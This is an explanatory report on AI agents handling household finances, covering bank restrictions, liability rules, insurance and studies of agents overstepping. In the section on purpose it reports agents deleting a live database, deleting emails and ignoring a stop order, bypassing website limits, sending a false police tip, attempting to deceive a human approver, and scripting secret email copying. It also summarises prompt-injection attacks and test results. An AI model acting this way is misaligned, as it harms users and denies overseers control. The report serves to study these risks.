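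Read-only access also doesn't prevent the data theft that Willison warned about, because the bank doesn't control what the agent can do elsewhere. If the agent leaked the names of the companies the customer pays, a thief could write a much more convincing fake bill.

A better rule would let an agent only read at first, then allow individual actions according to how easily someone could undo them. Freezing a card is a good early permission because the customer can unfreeze it. Booking a hotel room within a price limit and with free cancellation is another. Changing an address should come later, since the customer can correct the address but can't recall a bank card already in the post. Meta says Muse's users can choose whether it only reads their email or can also send messages, so consumer products can already separate some of these permissions.

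### Companies that block rivals

Several of the companies that refuse outside agents also offer competing services. Amazon has Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me, a feature that buys from other companies' sites. Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley, and JPMorgan is building Smart Cash, a service that moves customers' spare money. Such a company may consider outside agents dangerous partly because they compete with it.

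The companies can reasonably reply that they're able to test and change their own agents but not Meta's. The security risks can be real even if the companies also have a commercial interest. Amazon also says that its own agent identifies itself on other sites and lets brands opt out, which is roughly what it asked of Meta.

That reply would be more convincing if a company said what an outside agent had to do to be allowed access. TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* reports that Amazon doesn't allow external agents to use its store, so Muse might gain nothing by identifying itself. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* presents the banks' restrictions as lasting until the industry has secure ways to verify agents. That condition is more specific, but it doesn't specify how reliable an agent would have to be once a bank could verify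 it.

Without a standard, a block can go on forever. The agent can't get access without a good record, and it can't build a record without access. A trial could break the deadlock. If an agent made 1,500 transfers in a row without a loss, the bank could be about 95% confident that the chance of a loss was below 1 in 500, because an agent that failed that often would have only about a 5% chance of such a clean run:

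(499/500)^1,500 ≈ 0.05

The bank could run the trial with small sums to limit losses. The result would apply only to transfers like those in the trial, and it wouldn't measure the risk of theft, because thieves have little reason to attack a $1 transfer. Security specialists would have to test that separately by trying to trick the agent. Even so, a published trial with a pass mark would give providers a standard to meet and make it harder for a bank to use safety as an excuse to exclude a competitor.

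### The household agent, restricted by default

On this view, the household agent shouldn't pay bills or move savings yet. A strict reading of the Five Eyes guidance would also keep it away from her bank records and inbox, because both are sensitive. The guidance is for organisations, though, and the banks that blocked agents still let customers share some account data. A household could reasonably accept the same compromise.

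The customer could let the agent read her balance through a bank-approved connection, and put her bills in a separate folder so that it doesn't need access to the rest of her inbox. The bank's automatic payments would cover the regular bills. The agent would compare each new bill with earlier ones and tell her if the amount or the payment details had changed. If it missed a doctored bill, it could give her bad advice, but it couldn't send the money.

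After several months without a serious mistake, she and the bank could let the agent schedule payments to the electricity company, up to $200 a month, with two days to cancel each one. After a wrong payment, it would go back to read-only access. Permission to move her savings would come last, because that transfer involves the most money and she might not be able to reverse it. Until then she would have to move the $10,000 herself, which would take half an hour and, at the rates available in autumn 2026, earn her at least $320 more over a year.

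## The case for leaving the choice, and the loss, to the customer

The $10,000 belongs to the customer, and she could move it herself without explaining why. People who would leave the choice to her don't think the bank should have more say just because she uses software to move it. In their view, an agent acting for a person should be able to do whatever that person may do, and those who choose the agent and profit from it should carry its risks.

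The argument for choice is that the customer knows things the bank doesn't, such as how much she values her time and how much money she can afford to lose. FinRegLab's *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025) suggests that personal financial agents could help households manage their daily finances and build long-term security. A household whose savings earn 0.1% because nobody gets round to switching banks could gain a lot from such an agent.

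One argument for making the customer bear the loss is fairness to other customers, who would otherwise pay for her agent's mistakes through higher fees. The bank would also have less reason to refuse the agent if it didn't have to refund her for those mistakes.

Banks already treat human helpers this way. Under Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026), if a customer authorises her daughter to use her account, every transaction the daughter makes counts as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law requires otherwise. The bank doesn't ask whether the daughter can manage money, and the customer is responsible for supervising her.

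### Amazon against Perplexity

The first US appeals court to consider whether agents can legally enter a website for their users mostly sided with the users. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose agent can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that the companies agreed to pause this kind of shopping in 2024, and that Perplexity later resumed it by disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

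The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of covertly entering private customer accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop. Amazon's side of the argument is that a customer can let an agent use her account, but she can't give it Amazon's permission to use Amazon's computers. Perplexity called the lawsuit a "bald attempt" to keep people from using Comet, and said Amazon's real objection was that agents don't look at advertising.

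In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet agent from Amazon, finding "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal computer-hacking law. To win under that law, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year.

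The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. It held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, because Comet shops on Amazon only when its user directs it to. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

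In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on its hacking claims. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar agents. The lawsuit continues in San Francisco, and Amazon also says that unauthorised agents violate the conditions of use its customers have accepted. The ruling doesn't require Amazon to serve agents, and Amazon began blocking Muse within weeks.

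The court's reasoning could also hurt users. If an agent's visit to a website is legally its user's visit, a company can more easily argue that the agent's mistakes are also the user's. Several banks put that position into their contracts in autumn 2026.

### What the banks and Meta agreed to cover

Wells Fargo lets customers use agents, but "at your own risk". Under terms effective from 24 November 2026, it treats everything an agent does in an account as authorised by the customer and accepts no duty to monitor it. The bank also reserves the right to block particular agents, according to its summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026).

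A customer who wants to stop her agent has to withdraw its permission, keep proof, and show it to the bank if asked, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*. She remains responsible until the bank hears from her. The bank says this is because customers can cancel an agent's permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see the change. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, raised a harder case, in which a customer can prove that she told the agent to stop and it carried on anyway.

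JPMorgan's terms forbid customers to share their logins with outside agents. According to Exame's *Bancos dos EUA restringem agentes de IA no acesso a contas* (2026), a customer who shares them anyway authorises everything the agent does, even if it misreads or exceeds her instructions. The National Law Review gives the effective date as 1 January 2027, but More reports in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* that the agreement took effect on 27 October 2026. The bank also blocks outside agents when it can, so customers bear the loss without being free to choose an agent. Someone who thinks customers should accept the risk in return for access has no reason to support this arrangement.

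Realtid reports that Citi's customers bear the loss even if someone hacks the agent or it leaks their login details. The extra liability doesn't apply to Citi's own AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. That gives customers a reason to choose Citi's tools, which probably won't recommend another bank.

Meta puts some of its own money at risk. Muse comes with free cover of up to $1,000 a claim for damage, loss, price drops and other issues, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. Most of these sound like protections for purchases, so the cover may not extend to a bill paid to the wrong company.

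### When the customer has shared her login

The banks can't always enforce these terms, because federal law limits what a customer can lose to an unauthorised transfer. For a lost or stolen card, she is usually liable for at most $50 if she reports the loss within two business days.

Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. BankersOnline's *Part 1005* sets out an exception for anyone to whom the customer gave her "access device", meaning a card, a PIN or another means of making transfers. That person's transfers count as unauthorised only if she has told the bank that the person may no longer make them.

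The rule defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, according to the legal database Lexaris, so an agent isn't one. This probably doesn't help the customer. If the agent is her tool, she started the transfer herself. If the company running the agent started it, she gave that company her login, so the exception applies.

*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, treats the matter as largely settled in the banks' favour. But Realtid notes that no court or regulator has decided whether an AI agent falls under the exception, and *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026) reports that lawyers expect litigation over the question.

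A customer has a better argument if a thief caused the payment. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) explains that the official interpretation of Regulation E protects people who were tricked into giving away their login. If a thief hid an instruction in an invoice and the household agent followed it, the customer could claim the same protection. The bank could reply that the thief never had her login and only misled the agent that had it.

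She could also claim that the payment was an error. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, points out that Regulation E makes banks responsible for "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones. But it would be hard to argue that the transfer was incorrect if the bank sent the money where the agent told it to.

Other forms of payment have different rules. For wire transfers, Goodwin explains, a bank that follows an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith can generally hold the customer to a payment even if nobody authorised it. Credit cards give her more protection, because she can dispute a purchase she didn't accept or the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The seller usually bears that loss.

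### The open banking rule

A customer wouldn't need to share her login if her bank had to give her agent a separate connection. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to require something similar in October 2024, with a rule under Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule would have required banks to share account data for free with companies their customers had authorised.

Bank trade groups sued the same day, and a federal court in Kentucky stopped the CFPB from enforcing the rule. The first deadline, on 1 April 2026, passed without effect. The CFPB sent a revised proposal to the White House for review in August 2026 but had not published a final rule by early November, according to the National Law Review. The CFPB is reconsidering whether banks can charge fees and who counts as a customer's representative, and an agent's provider has a large stake in both decisions.

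Even the original rule would only have helped the household agent read her balance. A right to have an agent pay her bills would need a different rule.

### What changes in Europe

The EU's new product liability directive (2024/2853) makes it easier to claim compensation from the company that made an agent. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product.

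Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the software was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If she has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect if she shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can't avoid liability through its terms of service, and it remains responsible for defects that its own updates introduce.

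However, the directive compensates only for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial loss. If the household agent permanently erased the family's photographs, the customer might have a claim under the directive. If it sent her money to a stranger, she would have to rely on other laws, such as contract or negligence.

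### A $2,400 payment to the wrong roofer

Suppose the household agent has to pay $2,400 for a roof repair but sends the money from her checking account to another company with a similar name, and nobody can recover it. The table shows how much of it she would lose under each arrangement. The credit card row assumes the agent paid by card instead.

| Arrangement | She loses | Who pays the rest | What the result depends on |
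|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo's terms | $2,400 | Nobody | Whether federal law overrides the contract |
| JPMorgan's terms | $2,400 | Nobody | The same, and whether the agent got past the block |
| Regulation E, with a shared login | $2,400 | Nobody | Whether courts apply the exception to agents |
| Regulation E, after she told the bank to stop the agent | Up to $50 | The bank | Whether she reported the loss within two business days |
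| Meta's cover | $1,400 | Meta | Whether it covers a misdirected bill |
| Credit card | $0 | The company that took the payment | Whether she wins the dispute |
| EU product liability directive | The full amount | Nobody | The loss being purely financial |

She still owes the real roofer $2,400, so an uncompensated mistake means paying for the roof twice.

She could also claim against the agent's provider. Goodwin says US statutes don't settle disputes between users and providers, so the outcome would depend on what she asked for, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. She would have a good case if she had named the right company and the agent chose another. If she had written only "pay the roofer", the provider could blame her instructions.

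The table suggests that how the customer pays can matter more than which bank she uses. The contracts also apply only half of the principle that those who choose an agent and profit from it should carry its risks. The customer chose the agent, but the provider profits from it too, and in most rows the provider pays nothing.

### Whether she can judge the risk

A customer can meaningfully choose to accept a loss only if she has some idea how likely it is. The provider can count failed payments across millions of users, but she can't. According to Realtid, Forrester analyst Sucharita Kodali told Wired that most people don't even know what agents are.

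She is unlikely to learn much from the contracts. The March version of Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), which predates the clauses on AI, was about 418,000 characters long, or roughly 70,000 words, and would take almost five hours to read.

One reply is that people often take financial risks they don't fully understand, for example when they buy shares. A customer doesn't need to know the exact chance of a mistake if she can limit its cost. The investor David Sacks, quoted in The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), wants banks to support agents that users direct. He praises American Express's connection to Muse for letting users grant, limit and revoke access. But even he calls full access through a customer's own login a different category of risk that needs care.

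This is a good reply for small sums, but it doesn't address incentives. If customers bear every loss, a provider has less reason to spend money on preventing mistakes, and customers can't fix the software themselves. Making the provider pay for its software's errors, and the customer for her own bad instructions, would give each a reason to be careful about what they control.

Insurance could help with both problems. If one household in 200 lost $2,400 in a year, the average loss would be $12 per household, so each could replace a small chance of a serious loss with a modest premium. Customers could also use the premium to judge the risk, because an insurer would charge more for an agent that made more mistakes. Exame mentions that companies already sell insurance against agents' failures.

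Insurers would have to be careful about many customers losing money at once, which rarely happens with house fires. With a million insured households, the losses in this example would normally come to $12 million a year. But if a faulty update made a popular agent misdirect $2,400 for each of 100,000 households, the insurer would owe $240 million. It would probably need to cap its payouts or spread its business across several agents.

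### People who agreed to nothing

Some losses fall on people who never chose the agent. The customer may share her checking account with her husband, for example. When one owner of a joint account appoints a human helper, Wells Fargo treats all the owners as having made the appointment. If it treated agents the same way, half of the missing $2,400 could be his, even if he had never heard of the agent.

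Shops can also lose money when customers regret what their agents bought. Goodwin warns that a customer who simply dislikes the agent's choice has an incentive to claim that the goods weren't as agreed. Large merchants can use contracts to pass that risk to the agent's provider, but smaller ones often lack the bargaining power.

The potential loss of cheap deposits for banks is a weaker objection. The National Law Review cites one estimate that this could cost them $47 billion a year, but a bank has no right to keep a customer's savings, so most of that loss would result from ordinary competition. The objection is stronger if deposits leave so quickly that a bank fails or stops lending, because its other customers would suffer too.

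Supporters of customer choice can reply that responsibility for an agent should include the harm it does to others. Drivers choose their own cars, but most countries make them carry insurance for the people they might hit. A similar rule could require an agent's provider to insure it against harm to others. The insurance would work for a shopkeeper who can show a $200 loss, but not for a friend whose private messages the agent copied from the customer's inbox, because the friend may never find out.

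### What the customer could choose

Under this approach, the bank would let the household agent pay bills and move savings if the customer chose. The bank would first show her, on one screen, what she could lose and how to stop the agent. The provider would pay for the software's mistakes, and anyone who shared the account would have to agree.

She could also limit the loss herself, without the special credential that supporters of a verified mandate want banks to accept. She could open a separate account at a bank that allows agents, keep about $600 in it for the month's bills, turn off overdrafts and give the agent only that login. The $2,400 payment would then fail for lack of money.

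The same method wouldn't protect her savings, because the agent needs access to the whole $10,000 to move it. If the money went to the wrong account, she would lose at least $9,000 even after Meta's cover, so a customer who was free to choose would still have a good reason to make the transfer herself.

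## Does an agent's purpose predict what it will do?

A customer deciding whether to let an agent move her $10,000 often knows little more than what she has told it to do. Her instruction helps her judge the risk only if an agent with a harmless job is less likely to do harm than another agent with the same access. People who judge agents by their declared purpose rely on this being at least roughly true.

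An agent's purpose might not predict what it will do. The agent might do damage while carrying out an innocent task, the person who assigned the task might be lying about their motive, or a stranger might plant a different goal in something the agent reads.

### Innocent tasks that did damage

PocketOS makes software for running car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes the task as routine work in a staging environment, a copy of a system where developers test changes. When the agent hit an obstacle, it deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. This took nine seconds, according to Crane's account, reprinted in the AI Incident Database. The rental companies lost access to their reservations,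 although the hosting company, Railway, later said it had recovered the data, according to VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*.

The agent's task did not suggest a danger to live data. However, the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry notes that the agent used an access token with broad permissions. Someone who had checked that token could have known that the agent was able to delete the live database, though not that it would.

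Two months earlier, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had asked OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to wait for her approval before acting. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting messages and continued when she told it to stop. The real inbox was much bigger, and the software seems to have lost her instruction to wait when it condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory. Yue's purpose was the same in both inboxes, so she couldn't have used it to predict that the agent would behave differently.

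On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported a more varied set of cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on other organisations' websites, some of which belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Claude exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms it shouldn't have and bypassed restrictions on public data. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) adds that some of the behaviour occurred in internal use, not just in tests.

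Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. It responded by cutting live web access during its internal evaluations, which limits what the agents can do, whatever their task.

Cases like these prove that an agent given a harmless task can still take a harmful action. We can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because the news rarely covers agents that do their tasks correctly.

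### How often agents overstep on everyday tasks

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured this for everyday work. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, then turned them into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel, shopping and finance. For each task they wrote down three things:

- the user's instruction;
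- what would count as completing it;
- one or more actions that the instruction didn't authorise.

In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a coding error and consult an online forum. The agent may read the forum but not post there from the user's account. The test environment didn't stop agents from taking unauthorised actions.

Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, which made 6,864 runs. They then calculated:

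rate of overstepping = runs with at least one listed unauthorised action ÷ all runs

Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). Agents also overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, so a customer who sees that her bill has been paid can't assume that the agent did nothing else.

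The result doesn't show how often assistants exceed their authority in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from situations in which agents had already gone wrong and added pressures that might lead an agent to overstep. SmarterArticles nevertheless takes it to mean that assistants exceed their authority roughly one time in five, and Zhang and colleagues say much the same about users who delegate five tasks. The test could also miss some failures, since it counted only the unauthorised actions on each task's list and the tasks were fairly short.

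### Tests with the safeguards switched off

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber-security challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network, but in 10 of the runs they took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

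AISI's figures also show how the runs divide between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The purpose was the same in every run, so it can't explain why the results differed. The choice of model may explain much of the variation, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left instructions in public that later agents found and used, so a single bad run could have led to several others.

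AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks, and had given the agents internet access. OpenAI points out that the agents' instructions named the networks they could attack but didn't explain how they could use the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task. AISI says members of the public don't get models in this form, and that it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

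The institute later tested GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation, again with the cyber filters off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Astra completed an unrequested attack on software outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's own test put the two models in the opposite order. As Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports, OpenAI found that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Depending on the test, then, Astra is either much better than Sol at staying within its mandate or much worse. The results for Sol alone vary a great deal:

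| Test | What counted as going out of bounds | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's scope test | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Any unauthorised action on the task's list | About 15% |
| AISI's simulation | Completing an attack on software outside the task | 6.3% |
| AISI's July runs | Any unsanctioned action on the live internet | 3% |

These tests measured different things, so their results should not be averaged. But a model that oversteps in anywhere from 3% to 48% of runs has no fixed tendency to overstep that an assessor could look up.

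None of the rates from cyber testing applies directly to the household agent, because nobody has told it to attack anything and it would normally run with its filters on. Those filters offer some reassurance that it won't hack a bank, but they are much less relevant to the risk that it will send $2,400 to the wrong roofer, because a cyberattack filter isn't designed to block ordinary payments.

Clear limits seem to help with some models. In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cyber evaluations that were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic replayed parts of these incidents with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. In a simulated version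 of its incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

### People who lie about the purpose

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Its operators told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. They also split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless.

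Real security testers say the same thing about their work, which is why the lie was useful. A statement of purpose should change an assessor's mind only as far as honest people are more likely to make it than dishonest ones:

odds of honesty after the statement = odds before × (chance an honest person says it ÷ chance a dishonest person says it)

If everyone in both groups would say it, the fraction is 1 and the assessor learns nothing. The assessor also learns nothing from the instruction of a son who tells an agent to find a better savings rate for his mother's money but intends to put the new account in his own name.

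A provider's public description of its product is harder to fake than a user's claim, because a company that wants to sell hiring software has to tell employers that it is for hiring, and regulators can read the same advertisement. So the fraction can be well above 1 for an intended purpose in the EU's sense, even though it is close to 1 for what an anonymous user types into a chat. Proof would make a user's claim more informative too. For example, a genuine security tester can show permission from the company that owns the network, which a spy can't easily get.

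Misuse of Claude has continued since then. Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* describes one campaign, although the state of Jalisco and Mexico's electoral institute deny that anyone breached their systems. A threat report from Anthropic (2026) covers further cases up to August 2026. Such reports can include only the people Anthropic caught, so we can't tell from them what share of innocent-sounding requests are lies.

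### Goals planted by a stranger

A prompt injection can redirect an agent even when its user and provider are both honest. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 87 pairs of tasks. In one version, the agent came across a planted malicious instruction, and in the other it faced an ordinary pressure, which might come from a file, a message or an old record. The table shows how often each model took an unauthorised action.

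| Model | Planted instruction | Ordinary pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.7% | 18.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.5% | 21.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.9% | 28.7% |
| All four | 17.6% | 23.5% |

Agents overstepped more often when nobody was attacking them, but a planted instruction is more likely to send the money to a criminal, so attacks are not necessarily the smaller problem. The pairs had no version without pressure, so some of the agents in the 17.6% might have overstepped without it.

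Other measured attack success rates range from zero, in the 720 attempts on Claude Code that Anthropic reported, to more than 90%, in the study of 12 published defences that Willison described. Much of the difference arises because some attackers try harder than others.

Rehberger later found an attack that got through, but even a perfect score would have left some risk. If the 720 attempts had been independent, a true success rate of 0.4% would still have produced no successes about 6% of the time:

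(1 − 0.004)^720 ≈ 0.06

At that rate, a thief who sent doctored bills to 100,000 households could redirect about 400 agents.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to make unauthorised transactions. But OpenAI also suspects that training against prompt injection may have contributed to odd behaviour by one of its agents. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them.

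An agent's assigned task gives some idea of how exposed it is to fraud. An agent that pays bills has to read documents from outside the household, which a thief can forge. A thief has far fewer ways to deceive an agent that only adds up last month's spending from the bank's own records.

### What purpose still predicts

The worst incidents offer some support for judging agents by their declared purpose. Anthropic found no evidence that its models had goals beyond their assigned exercises, and in some cases the models tried to stop the task. AISI concluded that its agents took the unsanctioned actions to complete their task. The coding agent at PocketOS seems to have been trying to fix a fault. Anyone who knew the assigned task would have known what result each agent was working towards, but couldn't have predicted the methods it would use, which caused the damage.

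Purpose also helps predict who will be affected. A hiring agent affects applicants, and a bill-paying agent affects the household and the companies it owes. The prediction is less reliable when an agent acts outside its job. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a coding agent whose contribution to a software project was rejected because an AI had written it. The agent looked up the man who ran the project and published a post accusing him of discrimination. A list of the people a coding agent might harm probably wouldn't have included him.

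The severity of a mistake is easier to predict from purpose. A mistake in a mortgage payment usually does more harm than one in a reading list. But agents don't reliably take more care when more is at stake. In another set of paired tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped 17.9% of the time when the unauthorised action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy, and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. If a serious job needs extra care, people have to provide it through limits and checks.

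An agent's purpose is most useful for deciding which actions are out of bounds. One user might want an agent to delete an old email, but doing so was a breach of trust for Yue, who had asked only for suggestions. Even someone who grades agents only by their powers needs to know the assigned task to recognise a failure.

These are good reasons to set stricter limits on an agent whose job is hiring or moving money, but they don't justify relaxing the limits on an agent with dangerous access just because its job sounds harmless.

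### The data that would settle it

Nobody has published how often agents exceed their limits per task in ordinary use. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, has recorded more than 1,600 reported incidents in 2026, according to Mint's *Why is AI doing its own thing?*. That would be about one incident per 6,250 tasks if agents carried out 10 million tasks in that time, or one per 6 million or so if they carried out 10 billion.

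User reports have the same problem. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 4,367 that described a failure in how an agent handled delegated work. They warn that one can't use these posts to estimate how common such failures are. They also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice, so the worst ones may be missing from complaints. Companies can also miss severe failures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose two incidents it classed as "critical" until months after they happened.

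Providers could better estimate how often agents overstep by having people review a random sample of completed tasks, whether or not anyone complained. They would need to publish how many tasks they reviewed and how many failures they found, broken down by model, assigned task and permissions. They would have to review about 30,000 tasks and find no failures to be about 95% confident that agents overstep less than once in 10,000 tasks.

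Reviews on that scale are feasible. Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own transcripts for incidents. It used software to pick out 9.2 million and Claude to review those. OpenAI tested Astra in a simulation that used more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's work with Codex, its coding agent. Customers' transcripts would be harder to review because they contain private messages and bank details. Providers would first need consent or a way to remove that information.

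The most informative comparison would hold the model and the permissions constant and change only the task. Suppose two groups of agents have the same full bank login, but one group pays bills and the other only looks for better savings rates. If the bill-payers make unauthorised transfers far more often, purpose predicts behaviour and banks should take it into account. If both groups make them about equally often, and agents limited to a list of payees hardly ever do, a bank would learn more from an agent's permissions than from its purpose.

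## Can an agent's effects be foreseen well enough to grade it?

A bank can look up whether an agent is able to pay strangers. To grade the agent, it also has to judge how likely a wrong payment is and how much harm one would do. Every grading scheme assumes that somebody can make that judgement, at least roughly, before anything goes wrong.

### What the law expects people to foresee

In negligence cases, American and British courts generally ask whether a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated the kind of harm that occurred, even if nobody could have predicted exactly how. At PocketOS, for example, a careful engineer could have anticipated that an agent with such a broad access token might delete something important, though not when or how.

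This partly answers Faroldi's objection that nobody can list all the ways a general agent might go wrong. An assessor doesn't need the whole list if most of the failures on it lead to a few kinds of harm, such as lost money and leaked data.

The assessor still has to decide how much prevention is enough. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a rule for this in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. Under the Hand formula, someone who fails to take a precaution is negligent if:

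cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

If the precaution would prevent only some of the harm, the right-hand side should include only that part.

Suppose a company uses an agent to send 1,000 invoices a month. One in 500 has the wrong amount or goes to the wrong customer, and each mistake costs an average of $400 in refunds, staff time and lost business. The expected loss is:

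1,000 × 1/500 × $400 = $800 a month

A program that compares each invoice with the original order costs $300 a month and catches three-quarters of the mistakes. It would save $600 a month, so the company should buy it. If the agent made one mistake in 2,000 invoices, the program would save only $150 a month, and the company could reasonably do without it. The break-even point is one mistake in 1,000 invoices.

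The company can check whether its agent is above or below that point by running it on 5,000 old invoices. It should see about ten mistakes at the higher rate and two or three at the lower one. Frequent, small harms like this can mostly be predicted by counting mistakes in such tests.

Counting failures in a test doesn't work for rare disasters. Suppose the agent might also send the company's whole customer file to a stranger, at a cost of $500,000. If this happened once in 100,000 invoices, the expected loss would be $5,000 a month. If it happened once in 10 million, the expected loss would be $50 a month. The test on 5,000 invoices would probably show no leaks in either case, so the company would have to guess which precautions were worth buying.

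The EU's AI Act may require more than the Hand formula. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets it as requiring providers of high-risk systems to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If invoicing were a high-risk use, the company might have to buy the $300 program even if it saved only $150.

Teichmann also points out that the Act gives no numerical limits for harms such as bias or loss of privacy. The Act's criteria are often abstract, and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that they partly leave the provider or deployer to assess the concrete risk. Two honest companies could therefore reach different assessments of the same agent.

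### Small errors over many steps

Paying one bill can take an agent dozens of steps, from finding the email to confirming the payment. If every step is equally reliable and errors are independent, then:

chance that every step succeeds = (reliability per step)^(number of steps)

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
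| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

To complete 99% of its 50-step jobs without an error, an agent could afford only about one error in 5,000 steps.

Real errors aren't independent. An agent that misreads a bill at the start may get everything after it wrong too. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time could therefore complete anywhere from 50% to 99% of 50-step jobs perfectly, depending on how its errors are spread across jobs. The figure is 99% if all the errors fall in 1% of jobs, with every step in those jobs wrong. It is 50% if no job contains more than one error, because a 1% error rate over 50 steps averages half an error per job.

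An error also doesn't always ruin the job, since an agent that clicks the wrong link can go back. But an agent can also build on a mistake, which is why Syed and colleagues list compounding errors among the differences between agents and older AI systems. An assessor will usually learn more by testing complete jobs than by multiplying together the reliability of each step.

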